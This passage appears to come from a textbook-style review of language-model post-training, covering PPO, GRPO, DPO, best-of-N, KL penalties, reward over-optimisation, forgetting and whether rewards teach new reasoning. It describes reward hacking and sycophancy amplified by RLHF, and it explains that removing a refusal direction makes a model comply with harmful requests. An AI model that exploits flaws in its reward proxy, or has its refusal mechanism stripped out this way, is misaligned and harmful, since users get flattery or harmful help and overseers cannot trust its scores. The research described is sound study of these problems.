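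Generating answers is expensive, so developers want several updates from each batch. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, report that simply repeating the basic step on old samples often changes the policy by a destructive amount. Their algorithm, PPO, tracks the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the model generated the batch. For a token with advantage A, it maximises:

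min( ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The clip function holds ρ between the two limits, and ε is typically 0.2. If a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.10, the objective stops improving once that probability reaches 0.12. If the advantage is negative, the objective stops improving once the probability falls to 0.08. Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scoring a random policy as 0 and the best run on each task as 1. Clipping averaged 0.82, while the same method with neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39.

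Clipping limits how much the policy changes in each batch, but not how much it changes in total. The next batch starts with the token's probability at 0.12, so a dozen batches could in principle raise it to 0.89. The KL penalty is always based on the policy's divergence from the starting model, which is why PPO for language models has usually used it alongside clipping.

PPO also needs a baseline for each token. It trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the final reward from the text so far. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops this network and compares the answers to one question with each other:

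Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Every token in answer i gets the advantage Aᵢ. The clipping stays, and the KL term moves from the reward to the loss. DeepSeek's researchers sampled 64 answers per question and set β to 0.04. When rewards are 0 or 1 and only one of 64 attempts succeeds, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of about 7.9, which pushes the model very strongly towards whatever that attempt contained. If all 64 succeed or all 64 fail, the question provides no reward signal.

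### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by turning the closed-form solution around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives:

r(x,y) = β · log( π*(y|x) / π_base(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two answers' rewards. The intractable term β · log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Substituting this expression into the reward model's loss, with the trainable policy π_θ in place of π*, gives the DPO loss for a winner y_w and a loser y_l:

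L_DPO(θ) = − log σ( β · log[π_θ(y_w|x) / π_base(y_w|x)] − β · log[π_θ(y_l|x) / π_base(y_l|x)] )

Each answer's implied reward is β times the log of the ratio between its current probability and its probability when training began. An update raises the winning answer's log-probability and lowers the losing answer's, with most weight on pairs where the losing answer has the higher implied reward. Rafailov and colleagues found, in experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, that removing this weighting could make the model produce degenerate text.

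If 70% of raters prefer one answer to another, the ideal policy multiplies the starting odds of producing the preferred answer rather than the other by (7/3)^(1/β). At β = 0.1, the paper's default, that is a factor of about 4,800. The change is spread over all the tokens of both answers, so the average change per token is much smaller.

Most datasets, though, have only one verdict for each pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches a minimum, so in practice other examples and the end of training limit how wide the gap gets. Because the loss depends only on the gap, it can fall even when the winner becomes less likely, as long as the loser's likelihood falls further. The lost probability then goes to answers that nobody rated.

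As training changes the model, its output resembles the fixed answers in a DPO dataset less and less. A small experiment in *DeepSeekMath* isolates the effect of outdated answers using a simpler method, fine-tuning on correct solutions only. Early in training, solutions sampled from the starting model worked about as well as solutions sampled from the current one, but later the current model's solutions worked clearly better.

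### Best-of-N

The most direct way to use a reward is to have the starting model generate N answers and show the user the one with the highest score, without changing any parameters. In the three-answer example with N = 4, the user sees agreement unless all four samples are corrections, so the probability of agreement is 1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59. The kind correction has a probability of 0.35 and the blunt one 0.06. These probabilities are close to those at β = 1. With N = 16, the probability of agreement rises to 0.97.

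Best-of-N also reweights the starting model's answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) expresses this through the quantile U(y), the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than y. When no scores tie, best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability by N · U(y)^(N−1). This factor can't exceed N, so a one-in-a-million answer remains rare unless N is very large. The KL divergence from the starting model is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 5.9 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. The number of samples needed to move further from the starting model therefore grows quickly, by a factor of about 2.7 for each additional unit of KL.

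### How training departs from the ideal

Best-of-N follows its formula exactly, but reinforcement learning only approximates π*. Shapira and colleagues call the closed form for π* an idealisation because it treats each prompt's probabilities as freely adjustable. In a network, all prompts share the same parameters, so an update for one prompt shifts the answers to others. They expect PPO to come close to π* only if it runs nearly to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model.

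The gap between the ideal policy and what a network can represent can matter most when β is very small. If valid answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the ideal policy then drops the invalid answers and keeps all the valid ones in their original proportions. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a network that can't represent this distribution and has to trade validity against closeness to it. When β is small, even a slight gain in validity outweighs that closeness, so the paper predicts that training will concentrate on a few safe answers, an effect known as mode collapse.

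Implementations also compute the penalty in ways that don't match the objective. Developers can't calculate the KL divergence by summing over all possible answers, so they estimate it from sampled tokens. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) compared common estimators, placed either in the reward or in the loss. Only the simple log-ratio, subtracted from the reward, gave updates that were correct on average for the divergence in the objective. Two of the others made training unstable or caused it to collapse. The estimator that GRPO popularised gives the right value for the divergence on average, but the wrong gradient when placed in the loss. The penalty a developer monitors can therefore look correct while its gradient pushes the parameters in a somewhat different direction from the one that matches the objective.

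Some recipes, such as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a method for mathematical problems that require tools, leave the KL penalty out of the objective. This fits poorly with the view of Korbak and colleagues, who credited the success of RLHF more to the KL term than to reward maximisation. But it doesn't refute their argument about collapse, because without a penalty the optimum still puts all its probability on top-scoring answers. Clipping, small steps and the decision to stop training keep the model away from that optimum.

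Theory and small experiments support that reading. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards collapse to maximising expected reward itself, and a KL penalty only opposes that pressure. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that output diversity kept falling without the penalty. Adding it preserved some diversity but reduced accuracy on the training problems. This trade-off was worthwhile when the starting model was already capable, but a weak model needed to change more than the penalty allowed.

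Developers can also change the reference model that the penalty is measured against. In *DeepSeekMath*'s iterative version of GRPO, the current policy becomes the new reference at the start of each round. If every round used the same reward and reached its ideal solution, the factors would multiply, so two rounds at β = 1 would give the same result as one round at β = 0.5. In the example, agreement would rise from 20% to 53% after the first round and to 80% after the second. Several rounds at a moderate β can therefore change the model a lot.

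### Over-optimisation

Suppose the developer in the three-answer example wants kind corrections. The probability of a kind correction rises from 0.30 to 0.32 at β = 2, then falls to 0.29 at β = 1 and 0.16 at β = 0.5, even as the average reward keeps rising. Moderate optimisation helps because kind corrections rightly score higher than blunt ones, but stronger optimisation does harm because agreement wrongly scores higher than both. This is over-optimisation, an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

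Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge answers at every stage of many training runs would have cost too much, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

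The gold score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two curves fitted the results:

Best-of-N: R(d) = d · (a − b · d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods. Roughly, a sets how fast the true score improves at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces the gain. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to the starting score at twice that distance. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested it up to N = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where its slope is infinite.

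Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the policy could move further before the gold score fell. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning reached a much larger KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar change in score, so a given divergence doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in both methods.

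Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in true quality. Suppose the proxy score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores then still raises true quality, though only half as fast as the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to favour length may keep rewarding longer answers well past the point where added length helps.

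In these runs, the KL penalty did less than its role in the theory suggests. It kept the policy closer to the starting model, but the gold score at any given distance from that model was no better than without the penalty, so stopping training early would have had much the same effect. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. Their setup also treats the gold model as correct by definition, so it leaves out the error that arises when human raters prefer the wrong answer.

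DPO has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured the win rate of DPO and related methods, meaning how often GPT-4 preferred their answers to those in the dataset. The curve used for reinforcement learning also fit the rise and fall of this win rate well. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between distance and win rate but did not prevent the decline.

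Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true quality of answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation s. A set of M comparisons covers at most 2M answers, and even the best of those lies only about s · √(2 log 2M) above the average. A policy with a KL divergence of at most K faces a similar ceiling of s · √(2K). Together these give:

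Gain ≤ s · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

Here p is the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The bound implies that the useful KL budget grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons increases the budget by only about 0.7. A policy that exceeds this budget is mostly exploiting errors in the proxy.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, training the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A plain logarithm did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels contained noise, so the exact form is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Over that 500-fold increase in data, √(log M) grows by only 40%. The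 researchers selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model without training any policies, so the test stays close to the ideal formula but doesn't show how well the rule describes a real training run.

Recent work on verifiable rewards has also found limits to the penalty. *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that in long GRPO runs on mathematics, a larger β delayed the collapse of training but substantially lowered accuracy. *ARMOR* (2026) gives a possible reason. KL(π ‖ π_base) averages over the answers that the trained policy gives, so it penalizes the loss of other answers only lightly. In the three-answer example, a policy that drops the blunt correction, which used to be half of its output, and keeps the other two answers in proportion has a divergence of only 0.69. The reverse measure, KL(π_base ‖ π), would be infinite. As β rose in *ARMOR*'s experiments, the first measure fell sharply and the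 second fell much more slowly, which indicates that the policy was staying close to some of the starting model's ways of reasoning and losing others.

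## What post-training does to knowledge already formed

Reward training on code changes the same parameters that encode treaty dates and the capitals of countries. The KL penalty does little to protect those facts directly, because it only measures how far the model's answers to the training prompts have moved. Post-training could therefore damage knowledge unrelated to its purpose. It could instead leave that knowledge intact and change only how the model uses it, a view whose best-known version dates from 2023.

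### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training. If alignment, the paper's term for post-training, mainly teaches the model which style and format to use, a small set of good examples should be enough to turn it into an assistant.

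To test this, they fine-tuned LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, on 1,000 pairs of prompts and answers, without any reward. They took 750 pairs from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. The prompts varied widely, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant. The set totaled about 750,000 tokens.

Crowdworkers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF. These assistants had different base models from LIMA, so the comparisons mix the effects of pre-training and post-training. Alpaca 65B is a fairer comparison because it had the same base model as LIMA. It was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, but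 raters still tended to prefer LIMA.

Zhou and colleagues also found that LIMA could hold a coherent conversation although its fine-tuning data contained no dialogues, and that adding 30 dialogues made it much better at conversation. Thirty dialogues can hardly teach a model how conversation works, so most of that ability must have come from pre-training.

The experiment provides less evidence about knowledge, because raters judged whole answers and nobody checked which facts the model could state before and after fine-tuning. The success of 1,000 examples also doesn't show that a million would add nothing. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) review several objections of this kind in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. Raghavendra and colleagues (2024) and Lambert (2025) found that performance on many tasks kept rising with far more training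 than the hypothesis seemed to allow. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that retraining only the network's final layer wasn't enough for reasoning tasks such as GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues trace part of the dispute to the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "capabilities". They replace them with a quantity, the length of the shortest computer program that reaches a given performance when it can use the model:

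C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of program P on task T, given θ, is at least δ }

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and δ for the target score. The hypothesis is that this length is small for many difficult tasks. No one can compute the minimum, so the researchers searched for short programs, each of which gives an upper bound. A program could contain a prompt, a set of fine-tuning examples or some added parameters, and standard software libraries didn't count towards its length. The researchers compressed the text with the model itself, which stores a token of probability p in about log₂(1/p) bits, so text to which the model assigns high probability takes very few bits.

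On GSM8K, the pre-trained models tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without such help. A program of 4,358 bits, about as much data as a short paragraph of plain text, raised the open model Olmo3 32B to 72.2%. That is far too little information to teach a model arithmetic, so the base model must already have had most of what it needed, and the program led the model to use it. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%.

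Other results in the same study fit the original hypothesis less well. The pre-trained version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, scored no higher than 58.4% on GSM8K with any program the researchers tried, and it needed a program of about 6 gigabytes to level off. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and programs longer than about a kilobyte barely improved its score. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that post-training greatly shortens the program needed for strong performance. The rise from 58% to 83% suggests that post-training did more than make existing knowledge easier to access, although better programs for the pre-trained model may exist, and SmolLM3's post-training data included GSM8K's training problems.

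The evidence strongly supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which a pre-trained model needs little further training to perform many tasks. It doesn't show that post-training adds almost nothing, and separate tests are needed to determine whether rewards can create new reasoning abilities.

### Tracing a fact through the network

Test scores can't show whether a model still processes a fact the same way after post-training. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) used causal tracing, which swaps parts of one computation into another, to find which hidden states carry the information that determines the model's answer.

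The researchers showed the model four labelled statements, two true and two false, followed by a new one to label TRUE or FALSE. They ran the model three times:

1. They entered "The city of Paris is in France" and recorded every hidden state.
2. They entered "The city of Seattle is in France" and recorded those states too.
3. They entered the Seattle sentence again, but replaced one hidden state with the matching state from the Paris sentence.

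If the third run moves the model towards TRUE, the replaced state carried information about where the city is. The score for each replacement is log(P(TRUE) / P(FALSE)). Repeating this for every layer and token maps where the fact matters. Averaging over many sentence pairs, 238 for the city statements, removes the peculiarities of single examples.

Du and colleagues made these maps for the base model Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's fully post-trained version and a version with only SFT. In all three, the important states were at the two place names and at the last token. Across seven sets of statements, the correlation between the base model's map and a post-trained one ranged from 0.979 to 0.998. One set used facts from the SFT data, to check whether training on a fact moved it, and the maps still matched. Models from the French company Mistral gave the same result.

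The agreement is a little less exact than those correlations suggest. Before comparing the maps, the researchers set every value in the lower half of the range to zero and rounded the rest to ten levels, which hides small differences. Even after this, a single point on the map differed by as much as half the scale on some sets.

Du and colleagues then swapped hidden states between models. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained model, but states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Evidently, the post-trained model could still use the old way of representing facts but had also gained new ones that the base model couldn't use. The researchers suggest that a correction to an outdated fact in a base model could therefore carry over to its post-trained version.

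All these statements were short, and the model only had to label them. The maps show where information about a fact affects the labeling, but not whether the model would mention the fact when a user needed it.

### Truthfulness, refusal and confidence

Du and colleagues used a related technique for more general properties. They calculated the difference between the average hidden state for true statements and the average for false ones. This difference gives a direction in the space of hidden states that separates what the network treats as true from what it treats as false.

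This direction was very similar before and after post-training. A classifier built from the base model's direction sorted the fully post-trained model's hidden states with 80.9% to 98.9% accuracy, depending on the topic. This was always within four percentage points of the accuracy of a classifier built from the post-trained model's own states. Adding the base model's direction to the post-trained model's hidden states flipped its answers between TRUE and FALSE about as well as adding the model's own direction did. A post-trained model that tells a user something false may therefore still distinguish true from false internally.

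Refusal gave a different result. The researchers built a refusal direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. Removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. For the fully post-trained Llama model, the share of requests it refused changed as follows:

| Direction used | Harmful requests refused after removing it | Harmless requests refused after adding it |
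|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 0% |
| The model's own | 1% | 100% |
| From the SFT version | 36% | 98% |
| From the base model | 95% | 8% |

The base model's refusal direction hardly affected refusals in the finished assistant, so post-training must have changed how the network represents refusal. But the base model already refused 21% of the harmful requests. Its refusal direction also made the SFT version refuse 85% of harmless requests, which suggests that some of the old mechanism remained at that stage.

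Post-trained models also differ from base models in confidence, the probability they give to the tokens they produce. Du and colleagues examined entropy neurons, units near the output that sharpen or flatten the distribution of token probabilities without much effect on which token is most likely. The base and post-trained models had mostly the same entropy neurons with similar properties, so these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence, and the study doesn't identify what does.

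### Rewriting or reweighting

The post-trained models in that study had gone through SFT, and some also through preference training, so the results don't separate the effects of the two. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them for two unwanted behaviours: sycophancy (here, conforming to a view the user has stated) and getting stuck in repetitive loops.

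For each behaviour studied, including repetition and sycophancy, researchers collected text with and without it and recorded neuron activity on both. They then trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart using as few neurons as possible. Across 23 models, it selected 20 to 61 neurons for repetition and 42 to 101 for sycophancy.

Even these few neurons don't vary independently. If three of them always rise and fall together, a single direction describes all three. Wang and colleagues found the main directions of variation among the selected neurons. Together, these directions form a flat region they call a chart. When they strengthened the models' activity along the charts for repetition, repetition increased in every model.

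Training can then change a behaviour in two broad ways, which Wang and colleagues call rewriting and reweighting. Rewriting moves the chart, so that different patterns of activity now go with the behaviour. Reweighting leaves the chart in place but changes how often the model's activity falls within it, or how strongly that activity affects the output. The angle between the charts before and after training measures the amount of rewriting.

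The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B to show more or less of each behaviour, using SFT, DPO, or SFT followed by DPO. SFT rotated the chart by 25 degrees on average, and DPO rotated it by less than 8. When DPO followed SFT, the chart was 29 to 36 degrees from where it started, so DPO didn't undo the earlier rotation. The researchers conclude that SFT tends to rewrite a behaviour's internal geometry, while reward optimisation mostly reweights what is already there.

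This would fit the theory of reward training, since the ideal policy only reweights the starting model's answers. DPO's loss also compares every probability with its starting value, which SFT's loss does not. But the experiment is weaker evidence than the conclusion suggests, because DPO may have left the geometry unchanged partly by having little effect on the behaviour. On one measure of sycophancy, the model scored 0.37 after DPO training to increase the behaviour and 0.34 after DPO training to reduce it, compared with 0.89 and 0.44 for SFT.

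The controlled runs also used only one reward method, DPO, and one model, Llama 3.1 8B. A policy that learns from its own rollouts over thousands of steps could move much further. Wang and colleagues couldn't determine what changes instead of the chart, because their measures of how often and how strongly the model uses the chart varied across settings.

### Counting answers lost and gained

Neither kind of internal study measures how many facts a user would lose. Researchers usually compare average test scores before and after post-training, but an average can hide large changes. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2026) point out that learning the name of one American president doesn't make up for forgetting another. They therefore tracked individual questions, counting a question as forgotten if the model answered it correctly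 before post-training and wrongly afterwards, and as gained if the reverse happened.

Most of their tests are multiple choice, so some of these changes are luck. With k options, a model that guesses at random gets one answer right for every k − 1 it gets wrong. If its accuracy before training was a, then about (1 − a)/(k − 1) of its answers were lucky guesses. If its accuracy afterwards is b, a share 1 − b of those will turn into errors. The amount of forgetting to expect from chance alone is:

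F_chance = (1 − a) · (1 − b) / (k − 1)

The same expression gives the number of gains expected by chance. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, and its score falls from 80 to 70 because it loses 18 correct answers and gains 8. Chance accounts for 0.2 × 0.3 / 3 = 0.02 of the questions, or 2 in each direction. Subtracting these leaves 16 forgotten and 6 gained, while the average scores show only a drop of 10. The correction makes the simplifying assumption that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. A stricter count, limited to questions where repeated runs agreed, gave similar results.

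Harmon and colleagues applied this measure to nearly 30 pairs of models, before and after further training. They divided 12 benchmarks into nearly 100 smaller tests, which they grouped by subject. They call forgetting low when it affects less than 10% of questions, moderate from 10% to 20%, and high above that.

| Further training | Answers forgotten | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on code or mathematics | Low to moderate, and worse for mathematics models | Low |
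| Instruction tuning of a base model | Low to moderate, highest in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, highest in mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, but moderate in general knowledge and high in culture | Moderate to high, highest in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, little data | Low | Low |
| Reasoning training of an assistant, much data | Varied | Varied |

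Earlier research on training networks on one task after another had often found catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning wipes out much of the old. Harmon and colleagues found far less forgetting in models that developers had released. Larger models generally forgot less than smaller ones.

The "culture" category consists of only two tests, one on sports and one on film recommendations, so the high forgetting there may not hold for culture in general. The "knowledge" category includes counting objects and understanding simple stories as well as trivia. History, law and geography fall under "liberal arts", where forgetting was most noticeable in models whose reasoning training covered only a narrow field such as code.

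Much of the measured forgetting also came from how the models answered. Some code models wrapped a correct answer in a program, and others gave a number when the test asked for the letter of an option. Apparent forgetting in the continued pre-training models was much higher when the researchers gave them a plain question instead of one with worked examples. The worst outlier's losses were smaller when another language model read the answers instead of a fixed text-matching rule. Harmon and colleagues accept that their measure can count a failure to elicit a fact as forgetting. They also attribute many of the gains to models making better use of existing knowledge.

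One study of released models found no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning among the reasoning models. This seems at odds with the idea that SFT rewrites a network while rewards only reweight it, though the study behind that idea measured something different. The released models also differed in their starting points, amount of training and choice of data, any of which could hide an effect of the method. The clearest pattern was that models trained on a broad mixture of data forgot less and gained more than those trained on a narrow one.

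### The alignment tax

InstructGPT had shown the same kind of loss in 2022. After PPO training, it did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including translation from French and questions about a supplied passage. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax, a loss of ability that developers accept in exchange for a better-behaved model.

Their remedy, mixing pre-training text into the reward training, added a next-token term to the objective:

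J_mixed(π) = J(π) + γ · E[ log π(x) ]

J(π) is the usual objective, and the second term averages over passages x from the pre-training data. A larger γ gives more weight to predicting that text. Adding the second term greatly reduced the performance losses, and contractors liked the answers no less. The mixed version scored higher than GPT-3 on one test of common sense but still trailed it on translation and on some of the questions about passages.

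A stronger KL penalty worked less well, and some of the losses remained even with β at a hundred times its usual value. This is probably because pre-training text covers a far wider range of knowledge than the training prompts on which the penalty acts. The finding by Harmon and colleagues that broad data reduces forgetting supports this explanation.

Another proposed remedy is to average the model's parameters from before and after training. According to a 2024 paper that Harmon and colleagues cite, this reduces the alignment tax of RLHF. When Harmon and colleagues tried it, the results depended on how much training had changed the parameters. For OpenThinker, a reasoning model, the total change was 1.8% of the size of the original parameters, and averaging improved the overall score slightly. For OpenThinker3 the change was about 20%, and the averaged model often repeated words without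 giving an answer. For a code model it was 87%, and averaging with the base model damaged both general knowledge and specialised skills.

### Drawing out stored facts

If post-training can make a fact harder to reach, it should also be able to make one easier to reach. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested this with trivia in *Beyond Reasoning*. They gave short factual questions to three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, all already post-trained as assistants, and told them to answer without reasoning first. A larger model compared each answer with the key and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and GRPO used these rewards to update the model being trained. The researchers removed every test question about the same fact as a training question, so that a model couldn't improve by memorising answers during training.

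On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, the percentage of correct answers changed as follows:

| Training method | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 30.2 | 22.8 | 21.4 |
| SFT on correct answers | 29.5 | 25.4 | 23.7 |
| DPO | 30.5 | 23.1 | 22.9 |
| SFT on the model's own correct samples | 36.7 | 25.3 | 27.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 46.4 | 36.9 | 34.1 |

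Reinforcement learning also helped on two other sets of questions, with an average relative gain of about 27% across all three. It worked about as well with PPO as with GRPO. On Natural Questions, it raised a 72-billion-parameter model from 34.6% to 49.6%. Taking the most common of 32 answers from the original model gave only a small improvement. Yang and colleagues attribute the advantage to training on the model's current answers in a way that makes wrong answers less likely and right ones more likely, a combination the other methods lack.

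To find out where the gains came from, researchers took test questions that the original models had got wrong and sampled 128 more answers to each. After reinforcement learning, the models correctly answered about 52% of the questions that had 9 to 16 correct samples and about 84% of those that had at least 65. They correctly answered between 6% and 13% even of the questions that had no correct samples.

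A correct answer can be missing from 128 samples even if the model sometimes gives it. If its probability is one in 200 per sample, it will be missing about 53% of the time. Some of the repaired answers may also have been lucky guesses, but luck doesn't easily explain the close link between earlier samples and later success.

The pass@k results are consistent with this. After training, the model needed only one or two samples to match what the original model achieved with 16 or 32. By 256 samples, the gap between the two had nearly closed on Natural Questions. The original model could usually produce the right answer given enough samples, and training moved that answer from the tail of the distribution to the top. This is the reweighting that the theory describes, but the formula treats each prompt separately, while these gains appeared on questions the model never saw in training. Training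 must therefore have improved some general aspect of retrieving facts.

How much the model improved depended on which questions it was trained on. Yang and colleagues grouped questions by how often the original model had answered them correctly in 128 attempts, then trained on each group separately, using equal numbers of questions. Training on questions the model had never answered correctly produced 83% of the full gain, compared with 70% for those it answered correctly some of the time and 31% for those it answered correctly more than half the time. The model only occasionally answered the hardest questions correctly during training, but each time it did, the update made that answer more likely. It had little left to learn from easy questions, since nearly every answer to them earned the same reward.

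How much post-training helps depends on coverage, the chance that the model ever samples a correct answer. On SimpleQA, a deliberately hard question set, the models began at 3.6% to 5.4% accuracy, and neither reinforcement learning nor any other method made a meaningful difference. Stricter marking also limited gains on Natural Questions, where a reward that required an exact match with the answer key gave no credit to many correct answers with different wording. Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 30.2% to 32.1% under that reward.

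Some of the improvement may come from guessing rather than better recall. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both get a reward of zero, which encourages the model to guess at questions it would previously have declined. The marking seems sound, since human checkers agreed with the judge on 92% of 200 sampled answers and the judge never accepted an answer they rejected.

Reasoning before answering can also help a model recall facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) made four reasoning models answer without thinking first, and their recall dropped by an average of 6.9%. Explicitly telling the models to think step by step raised it by 0.8%. Ma and Hewitt take this small extra gain as a sign that training on mathematics and code hadn't taught the models the best way to reason about facts.

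### Adding new facts

Reinforcement learning can't teach a fact that the model never produces, but SFT can train the model on such a fact because its examples come from outside the model. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the model mostly memorised the trivia answers it was shown during SFT. Accuracy on the training questions rose quickly, but the effect on questions about other facts was small and inconsistent. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy rose from 23.5% to 29.5% on one set of these questions but fell by about a point on two others.

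In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied the side effects of fine-tuning a model on new facts. They first checked which facts the model could already produce, then fine-tuned it on question-and-answer pairs, varying the share of unfamiliar facts. The model learned the unfamiliar facts much more slowly than the familiar ones. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about facts it had known before, and these errors increased roughly in proportion to the number of new facts it had learned.

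A plausible explanation is that each unfamiliar example trains the model to state something its parameters don't support, and that this behavior carries over to other questions. SFT on a stronger model's answers carries the same risk, because those answers may contain facts the student hasn't learned. Gekhman and colleagues found that stopping training early limited the harm, since by then the model had learned most of the familiar examples but few of the unfamiliar ones.

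## Whether rewards can teach what pre-training did not

Reward training on trivia mostly helped models give answers they could already produce with enough attempts. Reasoning might work differently, because a model could solve a new problem by combining steps it already knows. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether rewards teach new abilities in this way or only make a base model's existing abilities more reliable.

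### One attempt or hundreds

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that rewards mostly make existing abilities more reliable. They gave the same problems to base models and to versions trained with RLVR, then measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every mathematics benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. Code and visual problems showed the same pattern.

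A single training run can produce both results. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of attempts, and training raises its success rate on the first to 90% but lowers it on the second to zero. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts, the base model will almost certainly solve both problems, while the trained model will solve only the first, so pass@256 falls from 99% to 50%. In one real run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

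Yue and colleagues also found that on the 2024 problems from AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, the trained model solved almost nothing that the base model couldn't. For two of these problems, they calculated how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions, and found that these solutions resembled ones the base model was already likely to write. By contrast, a model fine-tuned on solutions from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every k, so SFT on another model's text can evidently bring in new methods.

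### What pass@k can and cannot show

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

At k = 256, a problem the model solves in 2% of single attempts scores 99%, and one it solves in 90% scores almost exactly 100%. A large k therefore hides most of the improvement from reward training. That improvement matters to users, who usually see one answer and often couldn't pick the right one out of 256.

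Guessing can also inflate scores at large k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. To check this, Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one in 5 of 6 clear cases. Guessing therefore explains few of the base model's successes, although the AIME sample was very small.

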